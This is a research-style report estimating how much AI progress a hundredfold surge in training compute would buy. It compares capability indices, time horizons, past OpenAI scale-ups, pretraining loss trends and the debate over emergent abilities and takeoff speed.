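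METR's doubling time has shortened too. The long-run figure was 196 days in METR's January 2026 revision, still close to the seven months METR originally reported. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), a researcher at Redwood Research, gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Newsroom America gives four months for METR's chart as it stood before the November update.

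The pace may have risen again since. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings of METR staff who worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026. On Anthropic's own version of ECI, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With all developers' models included, the figure was 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on. But the public index also suggests faster progress. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The record a year before was 154, so if the old and new versions of the index are comparable,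 the frontier gained about 20 points in a year.

The table divides the same hundredfold surge, worth 18 points or 4.1 doublings, by each of these rates.

| Measure and period | Pace | Years of trend in a hundredfold surge |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, before April 2024 | 8 points a year | 2.2 |
| ECI, April 2024 to late 2025 | 16 points a year | 1.1 |
| ECI, late 2025 to late 2026 | about 20 points a year | 0.9 |
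| Time horizon, historical | doubling every 210 days | 2.4 |
| Time horizon, 2024 | doubling every 185 days | 2.1 |
| Time horizon, 2025 | doubling every 135 days | 1.5 |

The surge is the same in every row, but its value in years varies by a factor of more than 2.5. The amount of progress in a year of trend depends on the measure and the period of the fit, so "two years ahead" means little without both. The delivery delay makes the differences smaller in absolute terms. If the compute takes two years to arrive and rivals' runs grow 4.5-fold a year in the meantime, only about 6 points of the surge's advantage remain, which equals nine months of progress at the pace before April 2024 and less than five months at the pace after it.

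### Human standard deviations

Another way to interpret the gain is to compare it with differences between people. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt estimated that each tenfold rise in effective compute moves an AI system up by about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession. Someone one standard deviation above the average is better than 84% of their profession. He also estimated that the same tenfold rise would allow three times as many copies to run, each 1.25 times as fast.

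If methods stay the same, a hundredfold surge raises effective compute a hundredfold, a gain of 2.4 standard deviations. In a profession of two million people, that gain would move someone from the median, at rank one million, to about rank 16,000. Greenblatt assumed that effective compute ordinarily grows about 15-fold a year, so the same gain would take 1.7 years without a surge.

The estimate of how many standard deviations of human performance each tenfold increase in effective compute adds comes mainly from exams with known human results. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5, with gaps from 0.5 on the SAT to 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE, and Greenblatt put the difference in effective compute at 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. Among OpenAI's reasoning models, the steps from o1-preview to o1 and from o1 to o3 each brought about one standard deviation in competitive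 programming and in a mathematics competition. OpenAI had said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1. The Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero gave a higher estimate of 2 to 4, and the link between brain size and IQ gave 2 to 6. Greenblatt described the result as perhaps a bit above one, "with huge error bars."

Near the top of a profession, the answer depends heavily on the choice of scale. Greenblatt also considered a model in which each tenfold rise improves an AI's rank 20-fold. A hundredfold surge would then take a system from 1,000th best of two million to between second and third. Under the standard-deviation model, the same system would reach the level of about one person in 160 million. The two models fit similar evidence but assume different shapes for the extreme end of human ability. Greenblatt thinks ranks may work better around the best humans and standard deviations beyond them.

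### The objection that capability has no units

The broader problem is that nobody has shown that a rise from 130 to 140 on ECI is the same amount of improvement as a rise from 150 to 160, in the way that going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. The spacing comes from the S-shaped curve in the formula, which makes moving from 27% to 50% on a benchmark count as one unit (with α at 1), the same as moving from 50% to 73%. Another curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

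Time horizons are measured in hours, but hours are not units of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, had one of about 12. If capability were proportional to hours, that one update would have added more capability than the whole earlier history of AI. Taking the logarithm of the time horizon avoids that conclusion and also turns the exponential trend into a straight line. The choice between showing progress as an exponential or as a straight line is partly a matter of presentation.

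The benchmarks have also changed along with the models. Many of those introduced since 2024 test long chains of reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at, and METR's task set combines very short tasks with much longer ones. If the newer tests separate models more sharply, a steady improvement would look like an acceleration on both scales at about the same time. The four-measure comparison can't rule this out, because the only measure that shows no acceleration is also the only one built from a single benchmark.

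The objection weakens some claims more than others. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the models' order or dates, so it doesn't change when rivals match the model produced by a surge. But claims that progress has doubled its pace, or that a surge brings two years' worth of progress at the old rate, depend on the scale's spacing because they compare intervals in different parts of it. For those claims, a specific task whose value people already understand is a better measure.

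### Reinforcement learning and inference

All these conversions treat capability as a function of one run's training compute. That was fair when developers put nearly all their training compute into pretraining. They now divide compute among pretraining, reinforcement learning, and inference (running the finished model), each of which can grow separately. Mowshowitz saw little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in the loss record that OpenAI published in 2026, but their ECI scores are 126 and 152.

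Scaling up reinforcement learning can raise capability while barely increasing a training run's total compute. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of the compute, increasing it tenfold makes the whole run only 9% larger. Once it takes up 30%, another tenfold increase makes the run 3.7 times as large. Early gains from reinforcement learning therefore require little compute, and a trend fitted to the years of those gains may be faster than developers can sustain. Large increases in reinforcement learning also may not produce large jumps in capability. Greenblatt had thought that scaling it up might bring an 8-hour time horizon by August 2025, but progress by then was only somewhat faster than before.

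A trained model can also do better if it works on a problem for longer, so measured capability can rise without more training compute. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 9 points higher on ECI than GPT-4o mini, which had come out eight weeks earlier. With *k* at 0.168, a gain of that size would take ten times the training compute. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more inference compute all arrived within a few months of each other, so their separate contributions are hard to measure.

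A developer with a surge of money can spend it on inference as soon as it has the chips, without waiting for a new model. But it has to pay for inference again on every task, whereas a better-trained model keeps its advantage. Growth in chips measured in FLOP can also understate the growth in how much work they can do. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

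The 18-point figure has a related weakness. Its *k* comes from Llama models that did not use long reasoning, so it covers a surge in ordinary training, while the recent pace of ECI also includes gains from reinforcement learning and inference. Dividing the 18 points by that pace therefore understates the years of progress bought by a surge that pays for all three. An estimate should give a separate multiple for each, such as 30 times the pretraining, 100 times the reinforcement learning and 10 times the inference per task, because a model's capability no longer depends on a single measure of the run's size.

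## What past jumps in training compute bought

OpenAI has trained several models much larger than their predecessors, and the results allow a rough test of how much progress a surge in spending buys. GPT-3, from 2020, had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, was OpenAI's largest model at the time but seemed only modestly better than the models already available. In 2026, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's newest models fell faster than it had in years.

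Each test compares a new model with an older one. The frontier kept growing between the two, so the years that passed come off the lead, as the delivery delay did:

predicted lead = ln *M* / ln *g* − years since the older model

A negative result means that the new model arrived behind the trend.

### GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019 and GPT-3, with 175 billion, in May 2020. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. OpenAI never published a figure for GPT-2, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10<sup>21</sup>, so training compute rose about 150-fold. If the compute used in frontier runs grows 4.5-fold a year, a rise that large would take 3.3 years. The two announcements were 1.3 years apart, which puts GPT-3 2.0 years ahead of the trend. A forecaster in 2019 would probably have used the 3.4-month doubling time that OpenAI had recently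 measured, and would have predicted a lead of 0.8 years.

Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-2 overstates the jump, because GPT-2 was no longer the largest language model by 2020. Google's T5, from October 2019, used about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. GPT-3 used 9.5 times as much seven months later, which put it 0.9 years ahead of trend if compute was growing 4.5-fold a year, or 0.3 years ahead at the faster rate.

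To see how far ahead GPT-3 was, one forecaster looked at the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text that researchers had long used to test language models. The test measures perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and records the probability it assigns to "chocolate". After repeating this for every token in the text, the tester averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities. This average is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.8 on the Penn Treebank and GPT-3 had 20.5. GPT-3's uncertainty about each word was roughly that of a choice among 20 equally likely options, compared with 36 for GPT-2.

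The forecaster had charted years of results on this test and judged that ordinary progress would have reached GPT-3's score in another one or two years. Other developers took about that long, 14 to 18 months, to follow GPT-3 with their first English-language models of its size, including AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 and DeepMind's Gopher, though some of these might have come later if GPT-3 had not shown that the approach worked.

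In a 2021 discussion of the Penn Treebank estimate, a critic accepted that OpenAI might have moved the field forward by two years, but asked why anyone would have cared before seeing what GPT-3 could do. GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and the critic knew of nobody who had predicted in 2018 that this ability would appear at that scale. The perplexity trend did not show which abilities would come next, or at what perplexity a model could break into computers or support a large business. The critic suspected that the curve was smooth only because it averaged over thousands of separate abilities that each arrived fairly suddenly.

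The forecaster replied that people who extrapolate trends had made no predictions about these abilities, so their method had not failed. Many measurable abilities seem to follow perplexity. When Google tested a chatbot, for example, people's ratings of how sensible and specific its answers were rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell. The forecaster also found it suspicious that the supposedly sudden changes were always hard to measure, and invited the critics to name a measurable ability that would jump. In later experiments, perplexity predicted how well models of different sizes learned 74 multiple-choice tasks from examples, which supports part of this reply.

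Those experiments measured the relationship after the models existed, but the critic wanted to know in advance what a model with a given perplexity would be able to do. The same complaint came up again in 2026. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss in OpenAI's models.

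GPT-3 therefore supports using the conversion to estimate dates. It also shows that we can infer little from a date about what a model will be able to do. GPT-3's lead of a year or two on a newspaper-text test was surprising enough to prompt Jones to forecast projects a hundred times larger.

### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, almost two years after GPT-4. OpenAI did not publish its training compute. If a full GPT generation means a hundredfold increase in compute, half a generation should mean about ten times GPT-4's compute, or 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

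Growth of 4.5-fold a year would have multiplied frontier training compute about 19-fold over the same period. At that rate, the tenfold increase would have taken 1.5 years. It took almost two, so GPT-4.5 arrived about five months later than the trend implied. xAI's Grok 3, released ten days earlier, had been trained with about twice as much compute. GPT-4.5 was a jump only compared with OpenAI's own earlier models, so the formula does not predict that it would impress people who were following the whole field.

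GPT-4.5 looked even weaker next to reasoning models. By OpenAI's own figures, it solved 36.7% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released a month earlier, solved 87.3%.

GPT-4.5 did much better on pretraining loss. According to Mowshowitz, its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than a year later. OpenAI's other models barely improved on this measure in the meantime, so GPT-4.5 kept its advantage over them for longer than it would have over models whose compute was growing at the usual pace. If the compute for those other models had stayed level, a tenfold compute advantage would have lasted 2.1 years with methods improving threefold a year, or one year with methods improving tenfold.

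A shortage of data might also have held GPT-4.5 back. Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking AI experiments, reported that OpenAI's team no longer considered compute the main limit on its best models, because the supply of high-quality data had not kept up. If the amount of data cannot grow, all the extra compute has to go into parameters. In the scaling law behind the estimates of algorithmic progress, adding parameters shrinks one part of the reducible loss but not the part that depends on data.

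Suppose the two parts of the reducible loss start out equal and shrink at the same rate. If γ is 0.05, a hundredfold surge lowers the reducible loss by 18% with no new data, compared with 21% when data grows too. A balanced 59-fold surge would also lower it by 18%. If γ is 0.093, the equivalent balanced surge is 38-fold. On a trend of 4.5-fold a year, the lack of new data cuts the value of the hundredfold surge from 3.1 years to 2.7 with the lower γ, or 2.4 with the higher.

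A shortage of data matters less for smaller surges. On the same assumptions, GPT-4.5's tenfold increase in training compute would still have been worth an eight- or ninefold increase. The shortage is therefore a problem for very large surges, but it explains little of GPT-4.5's modest results.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

The number of years a jump is worth can depend heavily on the rate of progress used for comparison. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two lines to OpenAI's record, with the loss falling by 0.022 a year at first and by 0.156 a year since February 2026. Lowering the loss by 0.1 raises the probability a model gives to the correct next token by about 10% on average. This improvement takes 4.5 years at the old rate and about eight months at the new one.

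OpenAI's actual improvement was close to this size. Between February and mid-November 2026, the steeper line fell by about 0.12, while the old line would have fallen by less than 0.02. By AI Impacts' method, the gap of 0.1 is a discontinuity of about 4.6 years, but there is no discontinuity if the steeper line is taken as the trend.

Testing the conversion also requires knowing how much compute went into each model. Raschka wanted OpenAI's chart to show training FLOP on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI published only dates. A rough substitute is to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-4, since Astra used an estimated 50 to 100 times as much compute and came out 3.5 years later. At 4.5-fold annual growth, that increase would take 2.6 to 3.1 years, so Astra was 5 to 11 months behind the compute trend.

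OpenAI's models were behind the trend in compute but more than four years ahead of the trend in loss. Both can be true if the old loss trend came from a period when OpenAI was hardly scaling up its pretraining.

### Explanations for the fall

There is some evidence for such a pause. *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, dates its start to GPT-4o in May 2024. For nearly two years afterward, OpenAI trained new base models (models that have only been pretrained) such as GPT-4.5, but never completed a full-scale pretraining run that produced a main model it could deploy widely. SemiAnalysis, a research firm the article cites, believes o1, o3 and the early GPT-5 models all used base models from the GPT-4o period. OpenAI has not confirmed this. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis told clients that OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems and was working on a much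 larger model.

gw points out that the timing of OpenAI's releases fits this account. Greg Brockman described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as the product of two years of research. gw estimates that GPT-6.2, or a model that shares its pretraining, came five or six months after Spud. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time for at least one more run on computing capacity it already owned.

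A rough calculation suggests that a delayed scale-up could produce a fall this large. Suppose OpenAI's main models stayed near GPT-4's scale until 2026, and OpenAI then raised compute 50- to 100-fold and applied two years of better methods. If methods improve threefold a year, two years of progress is equivalent to nine times more compute, so effective compute would rise 450- to 900-fold. This would cut the reducible loss by 26% to 29% if γ is 0.05, and by 43% to 47% if γ is 0.093. The reducible loss would then have to start at only about 0.25 to 0.45 to fall by 0.12. The calculation can't confirm the explanation, because nobody knows how much of the loss on OpenAI's code is reducible, but it assumes only ordinary scaling and a backlog of research.

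The backlog could be larger or smaller than ninefold. At the rate Patel and Han found for small models trained on public data, two years of research would save only a factor of 3.6. They did not test synthetic data (training text written by AI models), and they point out that this omission matters a great deal if better data is the main source of pretraining progress and web pages are running out.

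Another possibility is that AI has begun to speed up the research itself. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR estimated that research progress had roughly doubled in pace by October 2026, mostly because of AI. The true figure could be anywhere from 30% faster to three times as fast (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*). Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that growth in Anthropic's training compute did not speed up over this period, so a compute surge did not cause the faster progress there.

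But a doubling is far too small to explain a sevenfold change at OpenAI. Even if AI had tripled the pace of research, a more than twofold change would remain unexplained. METR acknowledges that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers remain very uncertain.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, LessWrong user nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning explains the acceleration in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's ECI scores, and that Anthropic adopted it later. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not make a similar shift until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. This explanation would weaken the case that AI-assisted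 research sped up Anthropic's progress. It would not explain OpenAI's pretraining loss, which developers measure before reinforcement learning starts.

### A single step or a faster pace

A delayed scale-up would cause one large drop in loss before the decline slowed again, while faster research would lastingly speed up the decline. This difference is central to judging a spending surge, because a surge might cause a one-time drop without changing the later pace.

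In Anthropic's capability scores, it is hard to tell a one-time jump from faster progress. METR drew a single steeper line through the recent models, with no separate jump, and estimated that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. LessWrong user dprkay redrew the chart in several ways (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). Anthropic's largest models had been the Opus series until it introduced the stronger Mythos series. The data fit quite well if Mythos brought a sudden jump and scores then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. If the faster pace starts ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from Mythos, the figure is 1.69. According to dprkay, METR's evidence counts against a jump with no acceleration, but with so few models and such wide error bars, the apparent pattern could even be noise.

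OpenAI's record has only 13 models, and only a few came after the break. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham left out one unreleased model, which Mowshowitz says has an even lower loss than GPT-6.2. The fall had therefore not ended with OpenAI's newest release, but one more model is not enough to tell whether OpenAI is still working through its backlog or has found a faster long-term pace.

### Problems with measuring loss

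The way OpenAI measured the loss could also explain part of the break. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the comparison. If a new tokenizer packs more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. For example, if the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, an equally good model's loss per token would be about 5% higher. Without a correction, this would hide some of the progress made between 2023 and 2025 and make the old trend look too flat. That could exaggerate the contrast between the two slopes, but it would not create a steep fall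 among later models that all use the same tokenizer.

Ord also pointed out that OpenAI measured loss on code, and that developers have been putting more effort into training on code. A model can improve on code without improving as much on other text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov took 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download and measured the loss of their base models on web pages, code and a mixture of other text, all newer than the models' training data. The three measures were closely correlated, and choosing a different one hardly changed the results. This makes the focus on code a less likely explanation, though OpenAI's models might behave differently.

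Measurement problems probably affect the exact ratio of seven more than the direction of the change. The delayed scale-up is the simplest explanation for most of the fall, because it accounts for both the flat years and the steep months. Faster research may also have contributed to the fall.

### Progress that the loss does not capture

In December 2026, Kaplan responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's pretraining loss, which has also fallen over time. The two companies' losses are not directly comparable, because tokenizers and training data affect them. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but warns against relying on it too heavily.

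OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits to how low their models' loss may go before safety work catches up. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises two of the problems with this proposal. Developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the wait to find better training methods. Rivals facing a surge in pretraining compute could do the same, and might match the new model's abilities without matching its loss.

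Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on ECI and o3 scores 149. Much of the 22-point gain came from reinforcement learning, and some came from extra inference, since o3 reasons at length before answering. Using the earlier conversion of 18 points for each hundredfold increase in training compute, getting the same gain from scale alone would take well over 200 times the compute. At the trend rate, training compute takes about 3.7 years to grow that much, but OpenAI achieved the gain in the 11 months between the two releases.

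Pachocki sees pretraining as the source of the intelligence that later methods harness, and the strong results of recent models suggest that a better base model still helps. Ivanov estimated the size of each contribution. Among the 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed pretraining loss. The frontier for such models rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52%, 95% interval 35% to 75%) did not depend on better pretraining loss.

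A surge spent only on pretraining therefore gives a shorter lead. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year and methods improving threefold, a hundredfold jump was equivalent to 1.8 years of progress. If pretraining accounts for 48% of the yearly rise in capability, moving it forward by 1.8 years adds about 0.9 years' worth of ordinary capability gains. Ivanov's interval gives a range of 0.5 to 1.2 years. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, and a developer with a surge of money would presumably also spend some of it on reinforcement learning. Still, a lead in loss can easily be twice as long as the resulting lead in capability.

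### How much weight the cases can bear

The predictions depend a good deal on the choice of baseline and growth rate, as the table shows. They count compute alone.

| Comparison | Rise in compute | Years between models | Predicted lead | Observed lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-2 | about 150-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 to 2.0 years | 1 to 2 years |
| GPT-3 and T5 | 9.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 years | 1 to 2 years |
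| GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 | about tenfold | 2.0 | 0.3 to 0.5 years behind | no clear lead over rivals |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-4 | 50- to 100-fold | 3.5 | 0.4 to 0.9 years behind | 4.6 years on the old loss trend, none on the new one |

If methods improve threefold a year, the first row's prediction falls to between 0.5 and 1.2 years. Adding the correction for scale-dependent algorithms raises it to between 0.7 and 1.7 years. Someone who already knew the answer could therefore choose assumptions that make the formula match almost any lead from a few months to two years.

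The GPT-3 case could still have refuted the conversion. If rivals had needed five years to catch up, or had done so within weeks, no reasonable choice of inputs would have made the conversion fit. GPT-4.5 is a weaker test, because its compute is a guess and its reception depended partly on reasoning models released around the same time. OpenAI's loss record hardly tests the conversion while the compute behind each model remains secret. It is useful as a warning that a trend fitted to one company's slow years can make a return to normal growth look like a leap.

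None of these cases had a control group, and all three come from a company that believed in scaling and chose when to attempt it. Compared with rivals' models, the jumps were also much smaller than the surges this report considers. GPT-3 used 150 times as much compute as GPT-2, but less than ten times as much as the largest language model of the previous autumn. Nobody has yet trained a model with a hundred times as much compute as its strongest contemporary. The cases are good evidence that a tenfold advantage over rivals brings a lead closer to one year than to five. Applying the same formula to a hundredfold advantage assumes that data, engineering and rivals' behaviour will not change much over the extra factor of ten.

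## When a few years of progress could still matter greatly

The estimate in years measures how much extra compute a surge buys, but the consequences depend on what models can do with that compute. If capability rises steeply over a short range of compute, a surge that carries a model across that range could change a great deal, even if it is worth only two or three years of progress. A surge of the same size outside that range might change very little.

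### The same surge from different starting points

An S-shaped curve shows the effect. Let *x* be the number of orders of magnitude by which a run's effective compute exceeds today's frontier, and let *m* be the point at which a model succeeds at some valuable task half the time. Then

success rate = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−3(*x* − *m*)</sup>)

The 3 sets the steepness. At this value, success climbs from 5% to 95% over about two orders of magnitude. A hundredfold surge moves *x* from 0 to 2, with these results:

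| Point at which models succeed half the time | Success rate before the surge | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude below today's frontier | 95% | 99.99% |
| 1 order above | 5% | 95% |
| 3 orders above | 0.01% | 5% |
| 4 orders above | 0.0006% | 0.25% |

The surge is worth 3.1 years of compute growth in every row, or 1.8 years if methods also improve threefold a year. But the second row is the only one where it turns a system that almost always fails into one that almost always works.

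The delivery delay weakens even the result in the second row. If the compute takes two years to arrive, the surge puts the new model's training run only 0.7 orders of magnitude ahead of rivals' runs. If the threshold is exactly midway between them, the new model would succeed 74% of the time and the rivals' models 26%.

### The case for steep thresholds

Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known argument for such thresholds compares primate brains. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises it, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase made little visible difference, while the second brought language, mathematics and eventually spacecraft.

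A step like the one from chimpanzee to human brain size would take less compute than a hundredfold surge would provide. If neurons correspond to a model's parameters, and training data grow in proportion, quadrupling the parameters takes 16 times the compute, which is 1.8 years of growth at 4.5-fold a year. The analogy is loose, because human and chimpanzee brains differ in more than size.

Yudkowsky also expects the decisive step to come from a new idea rather than a larger version of an old design. The Wright brothers did not succeed by quadrupling the wingspan of a failed aeroplane. If Yudkowsky is right, a spending surge matters less, because extra chips cannot replace a missing idea, though they would allow more experiments.

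Language models provide more direct evidence. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Typically, scores are no better than chance over a wide range of compute, then rise well above it.

Arithmetic is one example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. Wei and colleagues give the training compute of the two larger GPT-3 models as 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. That is a 13-fold difference, or 1.7 years of growth at 4.5-fold a year. Going from 8% to 80% over this range implies a steepness of 3.4 on the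 S-curve above, slightly more than the 3 in the earlier example.

Another case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than chance, even with up to 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design might be the cause. But Google's PaLM, with no major change of design, rose above chance when its developers scaled it up about tenfold, to 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the equivalent of 1.5 years of growth.

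Wei and colleagues list the compute at which nine abilities appeared in models given only a few examples in the prompt, ranging from 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A hundredfold increase in compute from just below the lowest figure would have reached the levels for eight of the nine. Three of the nine come from the same benchmark, so the abilities are not all independent. The figures are also coarse, because developers had trained only a few sizes of each model. An ability first seen in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 might have appeared at any size above 13 billion.

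### Jumps that come from the scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most of these jumps result from how researchers score the answers. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exact match with the whole answer, and the other only when the model gives the correct option its highest probability.

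A short calculation shows how exact matching can create a jump. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets an answer of *L* tokens entirely right with probability *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. The table shows how the probability of getting a five-token answer entirely right changes as the loss per token is repeatedly halved.

| Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
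|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 2% | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 78% | 0.2 |

The first model would probably score zero on a test with 20 questions, although it gets almost half the tokens right. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. When they used many more questions, even the small models scored above chance.

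Berti and colleagues find this less conclusive. A model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. They also point to tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation, on which scores jumped even with partial credit. They consider Schaeffer and colleagues' definition of a jump too strict, because it requires the total rise in score to be more than 100 times the typical difference in score between one model size and the next. If four models scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total rise would be only 8.5 times the typical difference.

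For a spending surge, it matters less whether a smoother measure exists. Scoring with partial credit can make a jump easier to foresee, but it doesn't change what people can do with the model. An accountant needs the whole sum to be right, and an attacker needs every step of a break-in to work. When people need the complete result, the exact-match score is the one that matters, and it can rise steeply even if nothing sudden happens inside the model.

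Some jumps also remain when the scoring method changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues tested models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters at many points during training. On several benchmarks, scores stayed near chance until pretraining loss fell below a certain level, then climbed. The turning point remained when they replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

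Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that draws on both sides. They trained hundreds of small Transformers of each size to add long numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its data. At many sizes, the runs split into those that learned to handle longer numbers than those in training and those that did not. The chance of success rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained one model at each size could see a sudden jump. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of error.

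If this holds for frontier models, the result of a surge depends partly on luck. A developer that spends everything on a single hundredfold run can't tell from it whether a missing ability needs more scale or just another attempt. But the experiments used small models trained from scratch, or existing models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with one layer reset, so results may vary less between runs of frontier models.

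### Christiano's case for gradual progress

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects AI's usefulness to grow without large jumps because so many people are trying to increase it. If a slightly weaker version of a valuable system is possible, somebody will probably build it first and make money from it. He predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. However, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

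In reply to the chimpanzee argument, Christiano says that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. Simple changes might have made them much better at both, but there was little pressure to find them. AI developers look for anything that makes their products more useful, so they should find the easy improvements early. Yudkowsky answers that progress can be steady on some underlying measure and still have sudden effects. If an AI's effective IQ tripled every year, the rise from 5 to 15 might produce a minor academic paper, while the rise from 66 to 200 would transform society.

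Christiano's argument has become stronger since he published it in 2018, because spending on AI has grown enormously and fewer cheap improvements should remain undiscovered.

However, it applies better to ordinary growth than to a surge. When the frontier grows a hundredfold at its usual pace, developers release many intermediate models, and customers, rivals and governments can respond to each one. A surge can skip those releases, so the public would see three years of improvement arrive in a single model. The developer's own smaller test runs would give it some warning, but it might not share the results.

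### Predicting an ability before it appears

Thresholds would be less of a problem if developers could use small models to locate them in advance. Recent attempts have had mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it jumped, fell, changed direction, fluctuated or showed no trend. The pattern could also depend on the details of the experiment. Scores on one test of common sense rose and fell in one set of models but improved smoothly in another.

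Performance looks smoother across model sizes when the sample of models is larger. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang of two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 open models. None of the study's 12 benchmarks showed a sharp transition with size, though some scores levelled off or declined among the largest models. This does not rule out a surprise for a particular developer, because an average over thousands of models can hide a jump within any one family.

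*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits S-curves to the leading models' test scores against training compute. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, clearly rise with compute, but there is no such pattern on two mathematics tests.

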